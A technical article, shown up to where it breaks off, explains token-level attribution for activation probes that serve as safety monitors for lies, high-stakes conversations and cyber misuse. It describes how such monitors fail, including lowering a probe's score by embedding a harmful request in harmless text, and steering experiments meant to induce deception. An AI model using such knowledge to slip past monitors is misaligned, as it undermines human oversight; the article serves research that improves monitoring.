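# Token-level attribution from sentence-level classifiers on language-model activations

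## Classifiers on activations and three questions a token breakdown may answer

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers train probes to recognise properties of text, such as whether a sentence is about the environment, a reply is deceptive, or a conversation could end in serious harm. A probe normally gives one classification for a whole sentence or conversation. But the language model has a separate internal state for each token (a word or piece of a word), so anyone with a trained probe can also apply it to each token and colour the text by the results. The strongest colours then seem to mark the words behind the overall classification. Token-level attribution is the general name for methods that break a classification down by token.

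Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of neural networks to find out what each layer contributes, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Language researchers then used probes to study which linguistic properties a model's representations contain. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this work and its methodological weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*. More recently, developers have used probes as safety monitors that run alongside a model in use, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. Probes are attractive for this purpose because the model computes its internal states anyway, so monitoring them takes little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*,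 McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) matched the performance of medium-sized language models acting as monitors with about a millionth of the computation.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word such as "cotton" may stay whole, while "reclassified" may be split into two or three parts. Commas and full stops are usually tokens too, and chat systems add markers that users don't see, for instance at the end of a turn. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) excluded these extra tokens from one set of short training texts, where they made up 53% of the tokens, because they diluted the signal.

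The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, around 30 in smaller models and 80 or more in some large ones. Each layer produces one vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the activation, written h_i for position i. Llama-3.3-70B, the model McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a 20-token sentence produces 1,600 activations.

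Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After a few layers, an activation therefore contains information about earlier tokens as well as its own. This is called context mixing. The final position can draw on the entire text.

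### Training a probe on labelled sentences

Training a classifier typically starts with labelled sentences. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance matters). Three expert annotators had judged each sentence, and the label was 1 if the topic was present and 0 if not. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that the texts for safety probes are more often synthetic, written to order by another language model.

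The researcher runs every sentence through the frozen model and saves the activations at one chosen layer, one per token. Sentences differ in length and the classifier needs an input of fixed size, so a pooling rule reduces the activations to a single vector. The simplest rule takes their mean, h̄. Others keep only the last token's activation, or the largest value in each coordinate. A logistic regression then computes

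z = w·h̄ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The logit z can take any value, and p is z converted to a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe adjusts w and b so that p is high on sentences with label 1 and low on sentences with label 0, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

Researchers usually choose the layer by training classifiers on part of the data, testing them on the rest, and keeping the layer that does best. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80. Bajwa and Poesio, using a smaller Llama model with 32 layers, chose layer 12 for deception and layer 20 for high-stakes situations. Hazenoot and colleagues avoided the choice by training a ridge classifier, another kind of linear classifier, on every layer except the earliest and combining the layers' scores with a logistic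 regression. A breakdown of their probe's output would therefore have to cover layers as well as tokens. Their best environmental probe classified 95.1% of sentences correctly. Trained and tested on a fixed split of the data, their probes also beat the same models' yes-or-no answers in all twelve comparisons, by 6.1 percentage points on average, so activations can carry usable information that a direct question does not bring out.

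The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even for a probe that would be awkward to deploy. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. The same probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive cases when the alarm threshold was set so that 1% of neutral turns triggered it, and 56.8% when the threshold was set at 2%. These results don't measure whether the probe responds to the right words.

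### Labels for sentences, questions about words

In this recipe, only whole sentences are labelled, so training provides no information about which token matters. If a probe averages the token scores in a three-token sentence, scores of 9, 0 and 0 give the same result, 3, as scores of 3, 3 and 3. Training penalises errors in the sentence's logit, so it doesn't favour either pattern. A probe can therefore classify sentences very accurately while its token scores follow no pattern that any annotator had in mind. Some probes are trained on individual tokens, but if only the sentence is labelled, every token gets the sentence's label, including "the" and "of".

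The choice of which tokens to include comes closest to indicating location. Bajwa and Poesio restrict their deception probe to the assistant's reply because the instructions before it contain the words "honest" or "deceptive" and would give the answer away. In the example pair they print, that leaves 7 of 56 tokens. The restriction is useful but coarse, and the labels still give no information about location within those 7 tokens.

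People still want a token breakdown because a monitor that flags a conversation of several thousand tokens is much more useful if it also shows which passage triggered the flag. McKenzie and colleagues propose probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes doubtful cases to a larger model or a human reviewer. A breakdown could show the reviewer where to start reading. Their hand-written tests include a harmless request for a Barcelona itinerary with a request for help harassing people attached. Embedding a dangerous request in harmless text like this can lower the probe's overall score, and a passage-level view would help in such cases.

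A token breakdown can also help with debugging. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message as high-stakes when its writer had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and wondered whether that was wrong. The team attributed this to the word "emergency", and when they deleted it, the probe reclassified the message as low-stakes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained probes that learn how much weight to give each token. On a dataset of biographies, the probes gave weight to gender-related words, which matters if a probe is supposed to predict anything other than gender. A breakdown can also help someone justify a decision, since a person whose message a system has blocked may reasonably ask what in it was the problem.

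### Three questions

"Which words drove the label?" can mean at least three things.

1. **Division.** How does the probe's number divide among token positions?
2. **Cause.** Which input words caused that number?
3. **Reliance.** What did the language model itself rely on when producing its output?

The division question concerns the probe's arithmetic, and its answer depends on the pooling rule. The cause question concerns how the input text affects the probe's score through the layers below the probe. The reliance question concerns a different computation, the one that produces the model's output text.

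An example from Bajwa and Poesio separates them. A language model plays a salesperson, and a customer who is allergic to cotton asks whether a T-shirt contains any. In both versions of the scenario, the model says, in exactly the same words, that the shirt is polyester and safe to wear. In one version, the opening instructions describe a shirt without cotton, so the answer is honest. In the other, the shirt is cotton and the model earns a reward for a sale, so the answer is a lie. The probe scores only the 32 tokens of the answer. Across 27 scenarios of this kind, it distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.974 when it averaged over tokens.

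Dividing the score gives some distribution over those 32 tokens, perhaps with "polyester" in dark red. But the instructions must have caused the difference between the honest score and the deceptive one, since nothing else changed, and they get no colour because they lie outside the scored span. A reader who took the red words for the cause would therefore be wrong about every one of these pairs.

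The reliance question does not apply directly to these replies. They were written in advance, not by the model whose activations the probe reads, so the colours cannot explain a decision by that model to lie. (The probe in *AgentDecept* similarly reads the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes transcripts of Gemini.) Bajwa and Poesio could still test whether the directions they had found influence the model when it does write. They added each direction to the activations during generation, a technique called steering, and had another model rate the replies for deceptiveness from 1 to 10. The ratings moved by at most 1.4 points from a baseline of 2.1. This is thin evidence, because each setting had only 24 replies and nobody had checked the rater against humans. The experiment also tested inducing deception rather than removing it. Still, the results do not support the idea that a direction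 that detects lies so well also produces them.

In the T-shirt case, the model's own reliance mostly can't be measured. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) measured it directly for a simpler property. They found a direction in activation space that separates positive from negative sentiment, then erased it while Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, classified film reviews. They used reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Erasing the direction at every token lowered accuracy to 62%. Erasing it only at the commas lowered it to 82%, almost half of the full effect, while erasing random directions changed it by less than 1%.

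A comma has no sentiment of its own, so any information about the review in the activation at a comma came from earlier words such as "terrible". Those words are the answer to the cause question. But the model relies heavily on the copy of that information at the comma to produce its verdict, so the comma belongs in the answer to the reliance question. A probe along the same direction might well colour the comma red. Most readers would take that for a glitch, but it would mark a position that the model uses.

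### Faithful to which system?

The red comma looks wrong as an explanation but may be right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the standard terms for such cases. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful one potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the system reached its prediction.

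Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. This counts against the common practice of scoring highlights by their resemblance to the words that human annotators marked, which measures plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out. Highlights can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

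A token breakdown that contradicts expectations is just as hard to interpret. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports token-level attributions for probes that identify which type of relation a query concerns. The tokens with high attribution only weakly matched the words most characteristic of the predicted relation. The probes may use subtler cues than vocabulary, or the attributions may be poor, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

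Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose treating a heat-map as a claim and testing it, for instance by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. They also propose grading faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing, since any explanation simpler than the system it describes will fail on some inputs. These tests are still indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

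Probing involves two systems, the probe and the language model, a complication the general definitions don't address. An answer to the division question must be faithful to the probe and its pooling rule, which for simple probes is a matter of exact algebra. An answer to the cause question must be faithful to the probe and all the layers beneath it, because a word affects the probe's output through both. An answer to the reliance question must be faithful to the language model, which writes the same text whether or not the probe is there. Dividing up the probe's weights therefore can't provide evidence about reliance. That evidence has to come from changing something inside the model and observing what it then writes, as Tigges and colleagues did at the commas.

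## Splitting the score of a mean-pooled linear classifier over its tokens

When a linear probe uses mean pooling, its score can be divided among the tokens so that the parts add up exactly to the whole. The split can still be a poor guide to which words count as evidence, because training constrains the average over tokens much more tightly than the individual parts.

### The logit is the mean of the token scores

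Suppose a sentence has n tokens with activations h_1 to h_n and mean h̄. Then

z = w·h̄ + b = (1/n) Σ (w·h_i + b).

This holds because the dot product of w with a mean is the mean of the dot products, and the average of n copies of b is b. Each bracket is a token score, s_i = w·h_i + b, which is the probe's output on that token's activation alone. The logit is therefore the mean of the token scores, and the token contribution of position i is s_i/n.

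Researchers write the probe in both forms. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives a formula that pools the activations and then scores the result, while McKenzie and colleagues give the average of the token scores. Bajwa and Poesio also use the second form, and point out that it allows heat maps. They standardise the activations before scoring by subtracting a training average from each coordinate and dividing by its spread. The two forms are still equal, because w and b can be adjusted to include both steps.

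As an example, take a probe for negative film reviews and the sentence "The film was dreadful." Suppose the tokeniser cuts "dreadful" into "dread" and "ful", which makes six tokens with the full stop. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that an activation has only two numbers, and that w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the activation at "dread" is (1.5, 0.2), its token score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.3. Invented scores for all six tokens are:

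| | The | film | was | dread | ful | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Token contribution | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The scores sum to 6.0, so the logit is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. The full stop accounts for a quarter of the logit, which is unsurprising because context mixing adds information from other tokens to its activation.

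Dividing by n makes the same token score count for less in a longer text. "Ful" contributes 0.47 here but would contribute only 0.028 among a hundred tokens. This is a drawback if one word decides the label, but an advantage for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this kind of measurement on synthetic ten-sentence paragraphs, varying how many sentences were about the topic. By the identity, a paragraph's logit is the average of its sentences' mean token scores, weighted by sentence length, so it should rise with the number of sentences about the topic. With mean pooling, the rank correlation between the logit and that number was between 0.82 and 0.93 across twelve combinations of model and topic, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever pooling rule had classified best on validation data. Their probe combines its layers' linear scores with fixed weights,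 so the mean-pooled version still splits exactly into one contribution per token per layer.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used the same algebra in computer vision a decade earlier, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and called it class activation mapping. Their image classifiers pool features over all positions in the image and then apply a linear layer. Multiplying the features at each position by the weights for a class gives a map of where the evidence for that class lies. They set the bias to zero and summed over positions instead of averaging, which makes little difference for images because every image has the same number of positions.

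The maps located objects well, even though the training labels identified only what was in each image, not where it was. On a standard benchmark that allows five guesses at the object and its bounding box, the error was 42.9%, or 37.1% with a hand-made rule for choosing boxes. A network of the same family trained on bounding boxes had an error of 26.7%. These results are encouraging for token heat maps, but the analogy is loose. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on 1.3 million images with the pooling step in place, so its features could adapt to being pooled. A probe uses the language model's activations unchanged, and each token's activation already mixes in information from its context.

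### Gradients, probabilities and non-linear probes

Many attribution methods multiply an input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. For this probe, the gradient of z with respect to h_i is w/n. Gradient times activation is therefore w·h_i/n, which is the token's contribution minus its share of the bias, b/n.

More elaborate attribution methods give the same split. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. Because the probe's score is a sum of separate terms, one per token, both methods give token i a score of w·(h_i − r)/n, where r is the reference activation. Their results can therefore differ only if they use different references. Such agreement is unusual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*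 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Token scores depend on whether the gradient is taken of the logit or of the probability. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, chose mean pooling partly because it simplifies attribution. They multiplied each token's activation by the gradient of the probability. For a linear probe with two classes, using the probability instead of the logit multiplies every contribution in a sentence by p(1 − p). This keeps the ranking of tokens within a sentence but changes comparisons between sentences. The factor is 0.20 at p = 0.73 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so it shrinks the scores more when the classifier is more confident.

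A probe with more than two classes has a logit for each, and its prediction depends on the differences between them. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* therefore subtracts an average of the other classes' weight vectors from the predicted class's weight vector, with likelier classes counting for more in the average. It then splits the score given by this difference over the tokens. A feature that raises every logit equally contributes nothing to this score.

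Probabilities don't split this way. The six token scores in the example correspond to probabilities of 0.35, 0.52, 0.48, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.82, whose mean is 0.67, while the sentence's probability is 0.73. Averaging probabilities instead of scores can reverse the label. Scores of 5, −1, −1, −1 and −1 have a mean of 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, but the mean of the five probabilities is 0.41. A neutral token has a probability of 0.5, so it appears half red on a scale from white at 0 to red at 1.

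If the probe is non-linear, averaging its outputs over tokens can give a different result from applying it to the averaged activation. For example, if f(h) = max(0, h) and two tokens have activations of 3 and −3, the mean of the outputs is 1.5, but the output for the mean activation is 0. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* defines its mean-pooled neural-network probe as an average of single-token outputs, so that probe's logit still splits exactly over tokens. A network that receives the averaged activation has no such split, so dividing its score among tokens requires choosing an attribution method and accepting its assumptions.

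Cosine probes score a sentence by the angle between its mean activation h̄ and the average activation of each class. This requires dividing by the length of h̄, which depends on all the tokens together. The score splits exactly over the tokens if that length is held at its value for the whole sentence. Averaging the tokens' own cosine scores gives a different number.

### Why an exact split can still be arbitrary

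Training compares the probe's output with the labels only at sentence means. Suppose a vector u is orthogonal to the mean h̄ of every training sentence. Replacing w with w + u then leaves every training prediction unchanged, but it changes the score of token i by u·h_i, which need not be zero because only its average over each training sentence must be zero.

Suppose each activation in the example has a third number that averages to zero over the tokens of every training sentence, and that "The film was dreadful." is a training sentence. The original probe gives this number a weight of 0. Let its values at the six tokens be 2.0, 0.5, 0.6, −1.5, −1.6 and 0. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 changes the token scores to 1.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They still sum to 6.0, so the logit is still 1.0. But the full stop now has the highest score and "The" the second highest, while the contribution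 of "dreadful" has dropped from 0.85 to 0.33. Both splits are exact, and the two probes fit the training labels equally well.

Directions like u must exist whenever there are fewer training sentences than numbers in an activation. Hazenoot and colleagues trained some of their probes on 1,000 sentences, and activations in one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, have 4,096 numbers. A thousand means span at most 1,000 dimensions, so at least 3,096 independent directions are orthogonal to all of them. Single tokens can still vary in these directions, since a thousand sentences contain many thousands of tokens. Testing on held-out sentences rules out some choices of u, because the means of those sentences need not be orthogonal to u, but it still tests only averages.

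In practice, training returns one particular w because regularisation penalises long weight vectors. A component orthogonal to all the training means makes w longer without changing any training prediction, so the usual squared penalty removes it. The solution is then unique, but the penalty selects it because it is short, which has nothing to do with where the evidence lies in a sentence. Rescaling the coordinates, as standardisation does, changes which vectors count as short and can therefore change the heat map.

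Other ways of fitting the classifier give different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, a logistic probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes as its penalty shrinks to zero. The paper also constructs a family of directions from one set of labelled activations, ranging from the plain difference between the class means to directions that correct increasingly for variation within the classes. None of these methods takes the scores of individual tokens into account.

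With more training sentences, it can become impossible to change the classifier's weights without changing any training sentence's score, but many changes are still likely to have almost no effect on those scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for true and false statements on averaged activations that had 8,192 dimensions but varied substantially in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. A weight along a direction in which the averages barely vary has almost no effect on the sentence labels, though it may still affect the scores of single tokens. The paper also repeatedly trained a probe on all its datasets together and removed the probe's direction from the activations. The first five directions were orthogonal, and each had high accuracy across domains. Five such probes could agree about most sentences and still score their tokens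 differently.

It is therefore hard to judge from the weights whether two probes are equivalent. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested whether the similarity between probes trained on two different datasets predicts how well one probe classifies the other's dataset. The ordinary angle between the two weight vectors explained as little as 6% of the variation in AUROC. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more explained at least 93% in every condition. Since the data were again averaged activations, even near-perfect similarity on this measure is weak evidence that two probes agree on single tokens. Testing that would require calculating the measure from the variation among single-token activations.

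Even repeating the same training can produce different directions. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies puzzle-solving networks rather than language models, several maze probes had accuracies between 78% and 85% but unstable directions. One precaution that takes little compute is to train the probe several times, on resampled sentences and with different penalties, and trust only the colours that persist. This would expose much of the arbitrariness, but not a tendency that all the runs share, such as favouring short weight vectors.

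### Scoring tokens with a probe trained on averages

A token heat map also requires scoring single-token activations with a probe trained only on sentence averages. Averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens. If the activations in a 25-token sentence were independent, the standard deviation of their mean would be a fifth of that of a single activation. They aren't independent, so the real reduction is smaller, but single activations still lie well outside the range of the averages. The score of 2.8 for "ful" corresponds to a probability of 0.94, but this doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that "ful" is negative, because the probe's probabilities were never tested on single tokens in training.

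Some tokens have extreme activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports activations at the first token that are hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those at other tokens. This is mostly due to the token's position rather than the word itself. When *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B in first position, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced such a spike. Full stops and line breaks can also produce spikes.

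A spike can distort a mean-pooled probe as well as its heat map. An activation 1,000 times the usual size outweighs the other 19 combined in a 20-token sentence. If it is nearly the same in every text, its contribution to the mean is roughly a constant divided by the number of tokens, which mostly indicates the sentence's length. In the heat map, the first token may get an enormous score of either sign, making the other tokens look pale. Leaving the first token out of both training and display avoids the problem, but leaving it out of only the display hides a contribution that is still part of the logit.

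### From token scores to coloured words

Readers want to see words, so most displays join sub-word pieces. Adding the pieces' contributions gives "dreadful" (2.3 + 2.8)/6 = 0.85 of the logit of 1.0, and the word contributions still sum to the logit. Taking the mean of the pieces' scores gives 2.55, and taking the maximum gives 2.8, but neither preserves the logit. With the mean, for example, the scores of the five words (counting the full stop as one) average 0.69 instead of 1.0.

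Summing a word's token scores favours words that the tokeniser cuts into many pieces, which are often rare words and names. A four-piece word with a score of 1 on each piece ranks above a one-piece word with a score of 3. The sum is the right choice for showing how much of the logit a word supplies, but the mean or maximum is better for showing how strongly the probe responds to the word. In causal models, the mean has the weakness that it gives the probe's response to an unfinished word the same weight as its response to the finished one. In "dreadful", for example, the activation at "dread" can't contain information about "ful".

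The next choice is which score to show as white. Token scores include the bias, so zero is the probe's decision boundary. Without the bias, every score in the example rises by 0.5, and "was" moves from −0.1 to 0.4, from weak evidence against a negative review to weak evidence for one. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, this is a choice of reference, and the contributions sum to the difference between the sentence's logit and the reference's logit. A third option is to use the average training activation as the reference, so that colours show departures from typical text. Bajwa and Poesio note that the raw scores of a probe that uses the difference between class means are not centred on zero, so their signs mean nothing until someone chooses a reference.

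Subtracting the sentence's logit z from each token score s_i measures, up to a constant factor, the effect of removing the token rather than its contribution to the logit. Dropping token i from the average lowers the logit by (s_i − z)/(n − 1). Dropping "film" therefore raises the logit from 1.0 to 1.18, even though its contribution is positive, because its score of 0.1 is below the sentence's average. Centring the scores this way shows which tokens stand out within a sentence, but it gives every sentence equal amounts of positive and negative colour, whatever its label.

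The colour scale can mislead even more. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes for 55 categories of harmful request and drew heat maps of individual prompts. For each prompt and layer, it rescaled the scores as (s − min)/(max − min), so the lowest became 0 (white) and the highest became 1 (red). Every prompt, even a harmless one, therefore gets a fully red word.

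Suppose the film-review probe gives "The film was long." token scores of −3.0, −2.8, −2.9, −2.1 and −2.6. The logit is −2.68, so the probability of a negative review is 0.06. Yet after rescaling, "long" is exactly as red as "ful" in the dreadful review. Rescaling also hides whether a score is positive or negative. In "The film was dreadful.", the word "The" counts against the label but appears white, while "film", which contributes almost nothing, appears pink, with a rescaled score of 0.21.

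One of these maps shows the employment-scam probe on a prompt that Shah and colleagues wrote to cover five categories of harm. It highlights phrases such as "confidential company databases" and "client files", which they read as strong alignment with the concept. But these phrases fit data theft at least as well as employment scams, and the map would have highlighted some phrase in any case. Their ranking of words by the probes' own scores across 300 other prompts gives more reason for doubt. "The" scored 0.94 for both weapons and data theft, and the two categories shared nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise". The two probes seem to respond largely to something other than weapons or data theft.

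Shah and colleagues cite the high scores of harmless words as a reason to normalise and inspect the maps. But rescaling can't correct those scores because it preserves their order. If "the" ranks above "terrorism" before rescaling, it still does afterwards.

A better colour scale is the same for every text. White marks a stated reference score, positive and negative scores have different colours, and the end points come from a large sample of ordinary text, with extreme scores clipped. Bajwa and Poesio's maps use red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. With white at the decision boundary, "The film was long." would be entirely blue.

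## Last-token, maximum and window pooling

Mean pooling assumes that a text's label depends on how much evidence it contains. Taking the highest token score assumes that one bad token is enough to determine the label. Averaging over windows assumes that the evidence lies in neighbouring tokens. Reading only the last token assumes that the language model has already summarised the text there. The choice of rule therefore limits which tokens can receive credit, whatever weights the classifier learns.

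### Learning from labels for groups

This problem is a case of multiple-instance learning, which trains classifiers on labels for groups. Each group, called a bag, has one label, and its members, called instances, have none. In a standard example, the bag is a drug molecule and the instances are the many shapes it can fold into. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds to its target, but not which shape binds. For a probe, the text is the bag and the tokens are the instances.

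Learning about instances (here, tokens) from the labels of bags (texts) requires an assumption about how the two are related. The classical assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. A negative label then means that every token in the text is negative, while a positive label means only that at least one token is positive. If the label instead depends on the average over tokens, a negative text may contain strongly positive tokens, as long as the others outweigh them.

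Context mixing creates a difficulty that doesn't arise with the molecule. The "positive instance" that a probe learns to find may be a comma or full stop whose activation contains evidence from other tokens.

A classifier can also classify bags well but instances poorly. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this for probes that detect when someone is using a language model called Beam for cyberattacks. Another language model had divided long conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. The team trained pairs of probes that differed only in their labels, with one probe learning from the chunk labels and the other from a single label for the whole conversation. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%,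 on which chance is still 0.5.

| Training labels | Harmful conversations | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.939–0.947 | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 |
| One per conversation | 0.950–0.960 | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 |

The ranges cover three learning rates. Probes trained on whole conversations were slightly better than chunk-trained probes at recognising harmful conversations, but not far above chance at finding the harmful parts. The comparison somewhat favours the chunk-trained probes, because the test labels came from the same labelling process as their training labels, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that these probes carry a memory from token to token, and a conversation-level label doesn't penalise a score that stays high after the harmful passage has ended.

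### The same token scores under five rules

The token scores for "The film was dreadful." were −0.6, 0.1, −0.1, 2.3, 2.8 and 1.5. The table shows how much of the logit each token supplies under five pooling rules.

| Rule | Logit | The | film | was | dread | ful | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Last token | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
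| Maximum | 2.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Best two-token window | 2.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Highest moving average | 1.95 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 0 |

All five splits are exact, apart from rounding. They differ most on the full stop, which gets the whole score under one rule, a quarter of it under another and none under the other three. The comparison uses the same weights for every rule to isolate the effect of pooling. Training a separate probe with each rule would also change the weights, and therefore the token scores.

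### Last token

Last-token pooling computes the score z = w·h_n + b, where h_n is the activation at the final position n, so the final token gets all the credit. This is almost useless for finding which tokens caused the score, because whatever a word such as "dreadful" contributed reached the final full stop through the attention layers.

The same probe's scores at earlier positions are more informative. In a causal model, h_i doesn't depend on anything after position i, so it is exactly the activation the final token would have if the text stopped there. A last-token probe applied at position i therefore scores the text up to that point. In the example, the score jumps from −0.1 after "was" to 2.3 after "dread". Such a jump may come from the word itself or from the word completing an earlier phrase. Mid-sentence scores are also less reliable, because the probe was trained only on complete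 texts.

The last token isn't always part of the text. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt, for example one that asked whether the text discussed governance and ended with "Final answer:". The last token is then the same for every sentence, and colouring it doesn't show anything about the sentence's words. Classifying the sentence up to each token would require cutting it there, adding the rest of the prompt again and rerunning the model.

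The wording of the prompt also matters more with last-token pooling. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven prompts for governance on three models. Across prompts, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points for last-token probes and by 0.6 to 2.4 for mean-pooled probes. In all three models, the last-token probe did worst when the prompt was only the sentence itself. With 500 test sentences, these differences are close to the noise, but they fit the assumption behind last-token pooling, because a model is more likely to gather the relevant information at the end if the prompt includes a question that requires it. A monitor that reuses activations from ordinary conversations can't add such a question. This may be why last-token probes consistently did poorly when McKenzie and colleagues used them to detect high-stakes conversations.

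### Maximum

Maximum pooling takes the highest token score, z = max_i s_i. The token with that score gets the whole logit, and changing any other token's score has no effect unless the new score exceeds the maximum. A heat map of all the token scores is therefore misleading for such a probe. It would show "Dread" almost as red as "ful", although "Dread" contributed nothing to the result.

With maximum pooling, the gradient for each text passes only through its highest-scoring token. Training on a positive text therefore raises the score of whichever token already scores highest, which can reinforce a high score that arose by chance. Harmless texts provide a correction, because training lowers the score of their top token, then of whichever token replaces it. The main remaining risk is a high score for a word that is harmful in most of the training texts but innocent in the text being scored.

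"Maximum pooling" often also refers to a different rule, which takes the largest value of each activation coordinate across tokens, m_d = max_i h_{i,d}, and then applies the linear probe to the vector m. Hazenoot and colleagues used this version. The token with the largest value in coordinate d gets the credit for the term w_d·m_d.

In the film review example, w was (2, −1) and b was −0.5. Suppose the first number is largest at "ful", where it is 1.7, and the second is largest at "film", where it is 0.8. The pooled vector is then (1.7, 0.8), and the logit is 3.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 2.1. "Ful" contributes 3.4 and "film" contributes −0.8, although the probe's score for "film" alone is slightly positive. No token in the sentence has the activation (1.7, 0.8), so the probe has classified a composite of two tokens.

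With 4,096 coordinates and 20 tokens, each token supplies the maximum for about 200 coordinates on average, so the credit usually spreads over the whole text. Colouring the tokens by w·h_i + b doesn't reproduce this split. The result also depends on the coordinate axes, because rotating the activation space and the weights together changes which values are largest along each axis, even though every token score stays the same. Longer texts also tend to have larger maxima in every coordinate, so the logit can change with length even if the content stays similar.

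### Windows and moving averages

A window rule averages the scores of M neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

z = max_t (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−M+1}) / M.

Each token in the highest-scoring window contributes its score divided by M, and tokens outside it contribute nothing. With M = 2, the best window in the example is "dread|ful", with an average of 2.55. Averaging makes a single spurious high-scoring token count for less than it does under maximum pooling, but it also dilutes real evidence that is shorter than the window. If "dreadful." appeared in a 40-token window, the length McKenzie and colleagues used, and the other tokens scored zero, the average would be 0.165. Evidence in two distant places, such as a request and a later clarification, may not fit in one window.

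An exponential moving average has no hard edge. It updates a running score at each token,

e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_{t−1}, with e_0 = 0,

and the probe's output is the highest e_t. A token k positions before the peak has weight α(1 − α)^k, and tokens after the peak have none. With α = 0.5, the peak token and the three before it hold 94% of the weight. In the example the running score peaks at 1.95 on "ful", so the full stop gets no credit despite its score of 1.5. With α = 0.1, it takes about 22 tokens to accumulate 90% of the weight.

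Both rules suit a monitor that runs while text is arriving, since neither needs the end of the text. They locate a passage rather than a word. An average peaks only after enough evidence has accumulated, so the position of the peak does not reliably identify the decisive word.

### Long inputs and mismatched rules

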